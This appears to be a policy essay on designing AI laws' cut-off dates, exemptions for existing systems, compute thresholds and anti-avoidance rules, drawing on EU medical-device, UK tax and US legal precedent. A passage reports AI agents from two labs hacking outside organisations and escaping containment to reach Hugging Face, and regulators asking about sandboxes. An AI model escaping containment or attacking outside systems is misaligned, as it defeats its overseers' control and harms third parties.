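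The draft would let the Commerce Department's AI centre, CAISI, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities, or the inputs to their development, grow. This could reward front-loading in a new way. Suppose a limit allowed a company to increase its training compute by 50% a year from its level on the start date. A company using 4 × 10²⁶ operations could go to 6 × 10²⁶ in the first year. If it had hurried to 8 × 10²⁶ before the start date, it could go to 12 × 10²⁶, and its limit would remain twice as high every year afterwards. CAISI could prevent this by measuring growth from a date before the bill became public, much as AB 2013 reaches back to 2022.

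## How should an AI rule treat systems already in use?

California's AB 2013 could cover systems released since 2022 because it required only a document from developers. Complying with a rule costs more when it may force a company to redesign a system. The EU's AI Act exempts existing systems from rules of this kind, and one early sale can extend the exemption to every later copy. Legislators can protect people who rely on an existing system with a narrower exemption. They have to decide when the exemption ends, whom it covers, how much the system may change, and which date separates old systems from new ones.

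### Who needs extra time?

The best argument for a generous exemption is that it would protect small providers and the people who depend on their products. Yew and colleagues cite an estimate that the AI Act may add as much as 17% to development costs. A company with five staff and yearly revenue of 500,000 euros might have only one product, which helps schools decide which pupils need extra support. A compliance bill of 400,000 euros could close it, while a large competitor could spread the same bill over a hundred times as many customers. The schools would then lose a tool their teachers know, perhaps in the middle of the school year, and might replace it with something worse.

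The European Union's legislators accepted part of this argument in July 2026. They noted that most companies in the Union are small or medium-sized, and let independent companies of that size meet parts of the quality-management rules in a simplified way.

A company's size is a poor guide to the harm it can do, though, since a company with five staff can screen two million job applicants. Simpler paperwork and public help with testing would lower a small provider's costs without leaving those applicants unprotected. The schools can reasonably ask for enough time for their supplier to comply, or to find another supplier. That doesn't justify a permanent exemption, or one that covers schools that buy the tool later.

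### An end date based on redesign time

Old American power plants stayed exempt for decades because Congress set no end date. A backstop avoids that:

> A system in use at the cut-off must meet all the requirements within 18 months of the day they start to apply, even if nobody has changed it.

The transition period should be based on how long a competent provider needs to redesign an existing system. If reconstructing missing documentation takes three months, testing and retraining take eight, and an outside assessment takes four, an 18-month period leaves three months to spare.

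The length also determines whether an early launch pays. In the earlier example of a hiring tool, compliance cost 400,000 euros at the start and 100,000 a year after that, and launching early cost 150,000. A backstop after *T* years lets the company postpone the first bill and skip *T* years of the second. At a discount rate of 5%, it saves

$$S(T)=\left(400{,}000+\frac{100{,}000}{0.05}\right)\left(1-1.05^{-T}\right)\ \text{euros.}$$

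| Backstop | Saving (euros) | Gain from launching early (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 114,000 | −36,000 |
| 18 months | 169,000 | 19,000 |
| 3 years | 327,000 | 177,000 |
| None, software sold for five years | 833,000 | 683,000 |

The company breaks even at about 16 months. An 18-month backstop leaves it only a small gain.

The cost falls on providers whose systems will soon be retired, because they must either pay for a redesign they will hardly use or withdraw the product early. Legislators may also back down and postpone the deadline. When the EU's stricter law on medical devices began to apply in May 2021, it let manufacturers keep selling devices approved under the old law for a limited time. Legislators postponed the deadlines in 2023. According to the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on significant changes regarding the transitional provision under Article 120* (2023),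 they are now the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices, including most long-term implants, and the end of 2028 for most others. The group brings together the member states' authorities, and its guidance is not binding.

An extension gives manufacturers who waited an advantage over those who hurried to comply. The EU limited this advantage by attaching a condition. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Application of MDR Requirements to Legacy Devices* (2024) lists an active certification process among the requirements for the later dates, so a manufacturer can't spend the extra years doing nothing. An AI law could similarly end the exemption early for any provider that hasn't booked an assessment by the halfway point.

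### Exempt the customer instead of the design

Instead of exempting a whole design, as recital 39 of the EU's 2026 regulation does, a law could protect only those who already rely on the system:

> The exemption covers a customer that was using the system at the cut-off, for the purposes and number of users it had then. Supplies to anyone else must meet all the requirements.

Under this clause, launching the hiring tool in November 2027 would protect only its first employer. The provider would need a compliant version for the thousand employers that sign up in 2028, so it would still have to pay the 400,000 euros. Most of the cost of making software comply is fixed, so the clause removes nearly all the reward for an early launch. The schools' supplier would still benefit in full if it served only its existing schools.

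The law needs to define "using", or providers would hand out free contracts the week before the cut-off. It could require the customer to have made real decisions with the system in the three months before that date. Without the limit on users, a small bank with an exempt credit-scoring tool could buy a bank ten times its size and use the tool to score all the new customers.

The main drawback is that a provider may have to maintain two versions and issue security patches for both. Many online services would probably move everyone to the compliant version instead, which would help the people the law is meant to protect. Factory goods are harder to deal with, because a manufacturer with 300 finished scanners in a warehouse would have to rebuild or scrap them. The exemption should therefore include units built before the cut-off, identified by serial number. For medical devices, the EU lets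 manufacturers keep making new units of an old design until the end date, which is easier to administer and still limits the harm.

### Add up the changes

An owner who rebuilds an exempt power plant one part at a time can end up with a largely new plant. AI providers can do the same with updates. As with upgrades under California's SB 53, small steps can each stay within a 10% limit and still add up. Five updates of 8% each would leave a system 47% better than the original and still exempt:

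$$1.08^5\approx1.47$$

To prevent this, the law needs a fixed point of comparison:

> At the cut-off, the provider must file a record of the system's test results, training compute, intended uses, and the actions it can take without human approval. The exemption ends once the system has improved by more than 10% since that record, gained a new use, or become able to take new actions without human approval.

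The second update would then end the exemption. The record would also give authorities the list of exempt systems that they lack under the AI Act, and it would prevent a provider from later making up a more favorable starting point.

The rule for medical devices makes a fixed comparison of this kind for some features. If a manufacturer's approval covers stents from 10 to 30 millimetres long, a new 20-millimetre stent keeps the exemption and a 31-millimetre one loses it. The manufacturer can't reach 40 by adding one millimetre at a time, because the first millimetre past 30 is outside the approved range.

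It is harder to decide what to measure in an AI system.

| Measure | A change it catches | A change it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A more accurate ranking model | The same model sold for dismissals |
| Training compute | Long retraining | Switching to another company's model |
| Intended use | Selling a hiring tool for dismissals | A much stronger model doing the same job |
| Autonomy | Rejecting applicants without a recruiter | A stronger model under the same supervision |

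Capability is closest to what people care about, but a percentage change in score can understate an improvement. A system that goes from 90% to 98% correct answers raises its score by only 9% but makes a fifth as many mistakes. The test should measure the change in errors as well as in score. Providers also shouldn't be able to pick the questions after seeing the results.

Training compute is easy to add up over time, which makes it a useful measure for companies that train their own models. It is of little use for a hiring company that rents a model through an API, because such a company can replace the core of its product without doing any training itself.

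The Medical Device Coordination Group treats new uses and greater autonomy as reasons to end an exemption outright. A device loses its exemption if the manufacturer extends it to new patients or moves it from professional to home use, but not if the manufacturer narrows its use. It also loses the exemption if software takes over a step that used to require the user's input. This last test would also work well for AI. Suppose a hiring tool that used to rank applicants for a recruiter starts rejecting the bottom half by itself. Its model, test scores and training compute haven't changed, but an applicant may now be turned down for a job without anyone having looked at the application.

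A sensible rule would end a system's exemption when it is put to a new use or becomes significantly more autonomous. It would also count improvements in capability cumulatively and use compute as a trigger for further checks. Providers would have to rerun the tests after each substantial update. This might be very expensive for the schools' supplier, so the authority could supply the tests and run them free for small companies.

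### Leave room for safety fixes

A strict limit on changes gives providers a reason to leave faults alone, such as the hiring tool's bias against older applicants.

For medical devices, the Medical Device Coordination Group accepts security updates and bug fixes that return a device to its original specification. It also accepts larger corrections, including changes to the design, if the national authority has assessed and approved them. For bug fixes and security updates, the balance of risk and benefit must not get worse. An AI rule could adapt this:

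> A change does not count towards the limit if it corrects a fault, closes a security gap or reduces harm, and adds no new use or autonomy. The provider may release it at once but must report it, with test results, within 14 days. The authority may reject the exemption within 60 days.

The provider should be able to release the fix first because a security gap shouldn't stay open for two months while an official decides. But if a rejection put the provider in breach immediately, a cautious company would still hold the fix back, so the provider should get perhaps six months from the rejection to comply.

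Providers will be tempted to label ordinary upgrades as safety fixes. For example, a new ranking model may treat older applicants more fairly and also be 15% more accurate for everyone. The authority would have to determine whether a smaller change could have fixed the bias, and it would need engineers to do so. If only a redesign could fix it, it makes sense to let the provider keep the exemption until the backstop, because 18 months of extra exemption would harm the public less than 18 months of biased rankings.

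The carve-out permits fixes but doesn't require them. Exempt medical devices must already follow the new law's rules on registration, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. These duties don't require a redesign, so an AI law could also impose them on old systems from the first day. Authorities would then at least hear about serious faults.

### Set the cut-off at the proposal

Companies rushed to file patents and start solar farms because they learned of a cut-off while they could still act before it. British tax law calls this forestalling, and some British tax changes include rules against it.

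HMRC's *Accounting for Insurance Premium Tax*, guidance from the British tax authority, gives an example from 2017. The government announced on 8 March that a higher rate would start on 1 June. An insurer that received a premium on 15 May for cover beginning on 1 July had to pay the new rate of 12%, as if the money had arrived on 1 June. The rule does not apply to insurers that normally collect premiums before cover begins.

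The government did something similar when it put a 20% value added tax on private school fees from January 2025. Under HMRC's *VAT on private school fees*, the tax also covers fees paid from 29 July 2024 for terms starting that January or later. For AI, the clause could be simple:

> The exemption covers only systems that customers were using on the day the government published this proposal.

A company that hurried to launch a hiring tool after reading the proposal would gain nothing, but one that guessed what was coming could still act earlier, as Nash warned. Parents who paid school fees before 29 July fell outside the British rule, although *How does VAT work?*, by the law firm Mitchells Roberton, quotes a Treasury warning that HMRC might challenge lump sums paid before the school had set the fees for particular terms.

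An early cut-off also affects companies that weren't trying to avoid the rules. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than six years before the first high-risk duties will now apply. A company that launched a product in 2024 for ordinary business reasons would get no exemption. It would still have until December 2027 to comply, as it would with a new product. It would lose only the extra 18 months, which seems tolerable in exchange for preventing a rush.

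Separating innocent cases from avoidance can be more burdensome. When the government raised capital gains tax in October 2024, it also changed how it dated some sales that began before the Budget and finished after it. HMRC's *Anti-forestalling measures for changes announced at 30 October 2024 Budget* explains that some taxpayers who think the rules don't apply to them must make a claim and a declaration with their tax return. The tax lawyers Concannon and Fallon criticised the government for being willing to change a sale's normal treatment unless the taxpayer meets conditions and reports the case to HMRC.

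A law can instead target a company's motive. According to HMRC's *Commencement and transitional provisions*, the tax on residential property developers that began in April 2022 includes a rule against arrangements if a main purpose is to move profits to before that date. Such a rule spares honest companies, but the authority has to show why a company acted. For an AI launch, most of the evidence would be in the provider's emails, so a fixed date is easier to enforce.

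### What courts allow

A rule can apply a new duty to continuing conduct without punishing past conduct. Since 2 December 2026, EU law has banned using AI to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, however old the system is. The ban doesn't punish someone for an image made in November 2026, though other laws may.

American courts draw a similar line. Barbara Landgraf was sexually harassed at a Texas factory in the 1980s, and Congress created a right to damages for such cases in 1991, while her appeal was pending. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the US Supreme Court held that she couldn't use the new right. Judges presume that a statute doesn't apply retroactively unless Congress has clearly said otherwise, and they ask whether it attaches "new legal consequences to events completed before its enactment".

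By that test, fining a company in 2028 for failing to document a sale in 2026 would be retroactive if it had no duty to do so at the time. Requiring documentation for a system the company still supplies in 2028 generally would not be, even if the company had expected to keep selling it unchanged, because the Court said that upsetting expectations isn't enough to make a law retroactive. An order to delete a model because of how a company trained it in 2024 would be harder to classify, since it restricts future use because of past conduct.

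Judges use the presumption against retroactivity to interpret unclear laws. Congress can still pass retroactive laws, although the Constitution bars retroactive criminal punishment. The Supreme Court has named preventing "circumvention of a new statute in the interval immediately preceding its passage" as a legitimate purpose for such laws. Congress could therefore use the date a law was proposed as the cut-off for an exemption, but it should write that date into the law.

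In the EU, the principle of legitimate expectations protects people who reasonably relied on the existing law. The leading case on forestalling is the European Court of Justice's *Stichting Goed Wonen v Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2005). On 31 March 1995, the Dutch government announced in a press release that it would close a property-tax loophole from six o'clock that evening. Four weeks later, a housing association set up a foundation, granted it a ten-year right to use three housing complexes for less than they cost, and obtained a tax refund of about 640,000 guilders. Parliament received the bill in May, and the law took effect in December. The tax inspector demanded the money back.

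The association argued that the government had known about such arrangements for years, that nobody can be expected to read every press release, and that this one was too vague. The Court still allowed a law to apply retroactively from the date of its announcement in exceptional cases, if there is a real risk of large-scale avoidance before the law is passed and the announcement lets those affected understand the consequences. It left the Dutch court to decide whether the facts met those conditions.

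An AI exemption with an early cut-off should be easier to defend, because the provider would lose extra time in the future, while the association lost a refund on a completed deal. Another judgment on the Dutch reform, reproduced by Lexploria, held that legitimate expectations did not stop the government from withdrawing a tax option. The reform had a kind of backstop, because it let some landlords keep the old rule only until the tenth year after they began using a building.

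Rules that apply from the date they are proposed need a clear warning. In HM Treasury's 2011 paper *Tackling tax avoidance*, the British government promised that tax changes taking effect before they were announced would be "wholly exceptional". For changes that apply from the announcement, it promised to publish enough technical detail to give a clear warning, with draft clauses as soon as practicable. Tax Journal has warned that even occasional retrospective changes could harm Britain's reputation as a place to do business. An AI legislator who wants to use the proposal date should therefore publish the full text of the exemption that day, including what counts as a system in use, because a speech promising "tough new rules" would not give providers enough detail to act on.

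## Which starting events and thresholds are hard to manipulate?

If only systems that exist on the day a law is proposed count as old, developers have no reason to rush to qualify, but the law must also name the event that makes a new model subject to its duties. A developer starts training a model, passes a given total of computing power, lets its staff use the model, shows it to a few customers and may then release it to everyone. These steps can be months apart, and the developer chooses the date of each.

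### Easy to rush, hard to put off

The cost of moving a starting event depends on whether a firm moves it earlier or later. Suppose a law exempts every model whose training began before a cut-off. A developer can start a nominal training run the night before, much as a shipyard can lay a keel before a deadline. If the law instead imposes a duty when training starts, the developer can gain only by delaying training, which is expensive. At 2 dollars an hour each, 100,000 rented chips cost about 146 million dollars for every month they sit idle.

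| Event | Bringing it forward to win an exemption | Putting it off to postpone a duty | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Cheap, since a token run is enough | Expensive, since chips stand idle | Little, unless the developer must give notice |
| Passing a compute total | Expensive, since the developer pays for the computing | Cheap only near the threshold | Cloud bills and electricity use |
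| First internal use | Almost free | Expensive, since staff lose a useful tool | Almost nothing |
| Limited preview | Cheap, with ten friendly customers | Fairly cheap | Contracts and what customers reveal |
| General release | Expensive if the product is unfinished | Expensive, unless the company can profit without releasing | The public date |
| Yearly spending above a limit | No gain, since more spending brings duties | Expensive, except near the limit | Audited accounts |

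First internal use would be a bad basis for an exemption, because a developer could qualify a model by having one employee ask it a question. It is a much better event for starting duties, since few companies would keep a finished model from their own engineers for long. But the date is hard to prove, because the only evidence may come from the developer's own records and staff. Falsifying those records is illegal, and protecting whistleblowers would help expose it.

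General release has the opposite strengths. It is public and expensive to rush, so it works better as the trigger for an exemption than for a duty, which a developer can postpone indefinitely by keeping the model in-house.

### One model under four drafts

Suppose a law applies from 1 January 2028. A developer starts training a model in June 2027 and lets its staff use it from November. On 20 December it gives ten customers a preview, and on 1 March 2028 it releases the model to everyone.

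| Draft of the law | When duties start | What the preview gains |
|---|---|---|
| Exempts models first supplied to a customer before 2028 | Never for this model | A permanent exemption |
| Counts only general release | 1 March 2028 | Nothing |
| Covers any model in use on or after 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2028 | Nothing |
| Gives the first draft's exemption a six-month backstop | 1 July 2028 | Four months |

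If the duties cost 100,000 dollars a month and the developer retires the model at the end of 2029, it would pay 2.2 million dollars under the first draft without a preview. Giving ten customers a preview in December would avoid the entire cost. The backstop reduces that saving to 400,000 dollars. If arranging the early preview costs 500,000 dollars, the developer would still save money under the first draft but lose money under the last.

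Companies may limit a model to a preview for reasons unrelated to avoiding a law. In April 2026, Anthropic refused to release its Mythos model publicly until it had safeguards for the most dangerous capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI planned to give a similar model only to a small set of companies. Testing a model with few customers first is sensible, and a law shouldn't discourage it. But the first draft would grant a permanent exemption for taking this precaution.

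The draft that counts only general release has much the same weakness as SB 53's exception for evaluation, because the developer could keep adding customers while calling the product a preview. The law would need a limit on the number of users or a definition of public access.

The draft that covers any model in use is the hardest to evade, because a developer can escape it only by switching the model off. It is also the harshest on an unprepared company. A developer whose customers still use twelve older models would have to bring all of them into compliance by 1 January or withdraw them.

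### Models that stay inside the company

A developer may keep its best model in-house permanently. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November, reported that many employees no longer believed the two companies could safely release their strongest models. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

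Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes one such model, which Anthropic's staff use heavily for coding, agentic tasks and generating data. Anthropic had no plans to release it and said that it routinely trains exploratory versions for its own research. Neither report suggests that a company kept a model in-house to escape a legal duty.

A law based on release would miss unreleased models, even dangerous ones like those behind the attack on Hugging Face. Strict duties at release could also encourage companies to keep models for internal use. A company could make money by using its best model to design medicines or trade shares, without ever giving customers access to it.

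The EU's AI Act covers some models that companies use internally. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers' duties extend to models used in internal processes that are essential for a product or service sold to others, or that affect people's rights in the Union. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* cites a related rule in recital 97, under which a model also counts as being on the market if a company builds its own model into a system and sells the system. It is less clear whether the Act covers an in-house model that only writes training data for another model that the company sells. One could call that process essential to the product, but the company could reply that it might have obtained the data elsewhere.

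A separate dispute concerns models still in testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reported that the AI Office had found that the documents both companies volunteered were insufficient. The office formally asked developers of the most advanced models, among other things, whether the models ran in environments they couldn't break out of.

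Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued that the Act clearly doesn't apply to development and testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as put into service, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable once an escaped model affects the EU market, and said this had happened with Hugging Face.

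The Commission also told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that duties to reduce a model's systemic risk run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". These duties are easiest to apply to a model that eventually reaches the market, because the Commission can then ask how the provider managed the earlier stages. The text is less helpful for a model that never reaches the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes the Act as product legislation, built around placing on the market and putting into service.

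*EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* notes that the Act's exemption for development doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. But an agent that escapes by accident isn't part of a planned real-world test, so this limit may not settle the dispute. At the beginning of December 2026, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January.

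The official's test would be hard for a developer to game, since companies don't choose when an escape happens. But the authority would have to wait for an accident. Starting the duties at first internal use would let it check a company's containment beforehand.

The word "research" needs a narrow definition too. Yew and colleagues recall that Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a scientific exemption from international whaling rules. The AI Act's separate exemption for scientific research covers only models developed and put into service solely for that purpose. A model that writes a company's commercial software every day would have difficulty meeting that test.

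### Duties on the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes avoiding many of these questions by regulating the large companies that develop frontier models. Its sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. A developer above that threshold would have duties from 1 January 2028 whether or not it held a preview in December.

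A company could not avoid the two-year wording by spending heavily only every second year. If it spent $1.6 billion in 2027 and $400 million in 2028, the rule would cover it in both years, first because of its spending plans and then because of its past spending. Unlike California's revenue test in SB 53, the clause would also cover a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue more broadly that many dangers don't come from any single model. A spy might steal an algorithm that lets a rival government build powerful models of its own. A company might combine a capable agent with a weaker model that has dangerous knowledge of biology. Duties on the company can cover its security, its staff and how it combines its models.

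Regular reporting would also avoid arguments about when an upgrade becomes a new model. A company would report at set intervals on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in everything it was training, storing or deploying. It would also report major decisions between those regular reports. Three small upgrades would appear in the next report even if none counted as a new model.

One objection is that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already have ways to disregard these arrangements, such as the tests of common control in banking law. They also expect bad-faith splitting to be obvious because few companies work at the frontier. Their answer seems right for subsidiaries, but it is less convincing for two independent companies that spend $700 million each, one training a model and the other improving it under contract,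 because neither controls the other.

A company could also exploit the reference to plans by keeping its official budget at $990 million and approving another $200 million in November, which might delay its duties by most of a year. An authority would need internal budgets as well as published accounts to show that the company had planned the extra spending all along.

The more serious objection is that dangerous models may come from companies that spend far less. If a capability that cost $1 billion to develop in 2027 costs $50 million a few years later, a spending threshold will miss most of the companies that have it. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede they have no very good answer to this, though they think the companies at the frontier would still need special rules.

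A proposal in the legal publication Lawfare would bind every frontier developer to the rules of a self-regulatory body, with appeals going to a government supervisor and then a federal court. Critics fear that the industry would capture the body. The proposal still needs a definition of a frontier developer, so it doesn't remove the problem of choosing a threshold.

### What should count towards a compute threshold?

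Training compute is easier to check than most of a company's intentions. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, says compute is relatively straightforward to define, measure and verify, and correlates strongly with capability for a given type of model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier (2025)* adds that large pre-training runs need so many chips and so much energy that regulators can track which companies are scaling up.

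Chip records still leave some uncertainty about how much computation a training run used. If 50,000 chips each perform 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for 60 days, the total is about 1.3 × 10²⁶. If each performs 3.5 × 10¹⁴, the total is about 9 × 10²⁵, just below a threshold of 10²⁶. An authority would need training logs as well as the bill for the chips.

Advance notice would make those logs easier to obtain:

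> A developer must notify the authority before starting any run that it expects to exceed half the threshold, and must report its running total every month.

Under this clause, a developer planning to stop at 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations would already be in contact with the authority. The notice wouldn't trigger the full duties, so a mistaken estimate would do little harm to an honest developer.

The law must also decide which runs to add together. Suppose a company trains a large model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, uses another 1 × 10²⁵ to generate examples from it, and then uses 4 × 10²⁵ to train a smaller model on those examples.

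| What counts towards the smaller model | Total operations |
|---|---|
| Its own training | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| Its training and the generation of its data | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Both, plus the larger model's training | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |

Only the last method takes the smaller model past 10²⁶. But it could also cover a university that trained a tiny model on a few thousand answers from a commercial one. To limit this, the law could count earlier runs only if the same company or its affiliates carried them out. It would also need a stopping point. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask what should happen when a covered model only helps design a new one, which then helps design another. A workable limit would be to count earlier models that supplied weights or training data, but not those that only helped with design.

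A threshold based on training compute can miss a dangerous model even if developers count the compute carefully. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, outperformed many frontier models at coding, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in California's vetoed SB 1047. Models like it improve partly by using more computing power on each answer after training, which a training threshold doesn't count.

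A capability test could therefore be a second way into the strict class. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such a test gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. That objection is strong if testing is voluntary. But if every run that required advance notice also required a standard set of tests, a developer couldn't stay outside the class by declining to test.

However, tests can become outdated. Axios reported that Anthropic, discussing Model 2, said the company's most concrete task-based evaluations no longer captured increases in capability. Two models may both score 99% on a test even though one is far more capable. The authority would need to replace its tests often and keep some questions secret.

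A threshold can also move with the technology. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, notes that the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and lets the Commission amend its thresholds without a new act of Parliament. The think tank wants Congress to have the Commerce Department's AI centre, CAISI, develop a similar definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks. But a developer can't fully predict its own duties if they depend on what its rivals achieve.

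### Can a law simply forbid avoidance?

A legislator who can't foresee every trick might widen the British rule on property developers' profits into a general one:

> The authority may disregard an arrangement if one of its main purposes is to avoid or delay a duty and the arrangement defeats the purpose of this law.

The authority would still have to prove a motive, which would be hard if three of the ten preview customers were hospitals that had been asking for the model since summer. A company can want customer feedback and an exemption at the same time. The phrase "one of its main purposes" could also cover ordinary planning by a developer that reads the law carefully.

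Vague criteria are a legal problem as well as a practical one. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) explains that a US agency must support its criteria with evidence and apply them consistently, or a court may strike them down as arbitrary. Any standards for approving models before release must also be clear if courts treat models or their outputs as protected speech.

An anti-avoidance rule is therefore safer as a supplement to definite dates. The law could list examples, such as a contract that ends within a month of the cut-off, and let developers ask for a binding answer before acting. It could also limit the consequence to losing the exemption, except for developers that lie about their number of customers, which should still be fined. A developer that misjudged an unclear case would then have to comply from the authority's decision onwards, without a fine for the months before.

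### Rules that change more slowly than models

An authority may discover a loophole long before it can close it. For a significant federal rule in the United States, Mark and Scher describe a White House review of up to 90 days, a public comment period of 30 to 60 days and a second review of up to 90 days. These steps can take up to 240 days, not counting the time needed to write the rule and answer the comments. A complex rule may need a 180-day comment period, which raises the maximum to 360 days.

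An agency needs separate approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act to ask companies for new information. Mark and Scher estimate that this takes up to 208 days, though the steps they list add up to 268. An agency may need most of a year before it can send developers a new questionnaire.

The published proposal also gives developers at least 150 days' warning, 60 for comments and 90 for the final review, in which to finish a release under the old rule. American law lets agencies skip the comments for "good cause", and courts have accepted this exception when advance notice would itself cause harm. In one case from the 1970s, notice of a measure to equalise fuel prices could have disrupted the market before the measure began. An agency closing a loophole in an exemption could make a similar argument, but courts read the exception narrowly.

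Mark and Scher, who favour strict control of dangerous AI and give speed great weight, want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this procedure. But comments can reveal that a definition would cover the wrong companies, and courts may strike down a rule that an agency issues with little explanation, as one did with the IRS's notice on solar projects. Congress could keep comments and still limit the delay by letting the agency immediately issue a temporary rule that would lapse after a year unless the agency had completed the full procedure.

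Congress also has to give the agency clear authority. Under the major questions doctrine, American courts expect explicit permission from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic or political importance. A law that says the agency may lower the compute threshold and add capability tests is more likely to survive a court challenge than one that only tells it to keep frontier AI safe.

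### Does a hard deadline hasten unsafe releases?

A deadline could do harm if it led a company to release a model before finishing its tests. Companies already have commercial reasons to hurry. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes executives who fear they will lose the lead if they hold back, and several employees told Mills they feared their executives would put profit above safety. But companies sometimes wait. In August 2026, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities.

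The danger that a firm will release a model early to beat the deadline depends on what the law requires. Suppose the model in the calendar would earn 50 million dollars a month. Releasing it on 1 January instead of 1 March would bring in another 100 million regardless of the law. Releasing it on 31 December to avoid 2.2 million dollars of paperwork would add only about 2% to that incentive. If the new law let a regulator block the model, and there was a 10% chance of losing a year's sales, beating the deadline would avoid another 60 million in expected losses.

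The draft that counts only general release creates the greatest danger, because the developer has to release an unfinished model to everyone before January to escape the duties. Under the draft that exempts earlier supplies, a small preview is enough, which exposes fewer people. The draft that covers any model in use exempts neither kind of release, so the developer can keep testing until March without losing an exemption.

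There is no documented case of a company rushing out an unsafe AI model to beat a legal deadline, and OpenAI released GPT-5 five days too late to get the EU's extra two years to comply. But no AI law has yet combined a cut-off with a power to block frontier models before release, so past behaviour is weak evidence of how companies would respond to such a law.

If developers need six more months, legislators could start the duties on 1 July 2028 for every model in use, instead of starting them in January and exempting earlier models until July. All developers would then have the same time to prepare, and none would gain anything from the December preview. The March release would go without the full duties for four months, but the law could still require advance notice and incident reports from 1 January, since developers can provide both without redesigning their models.
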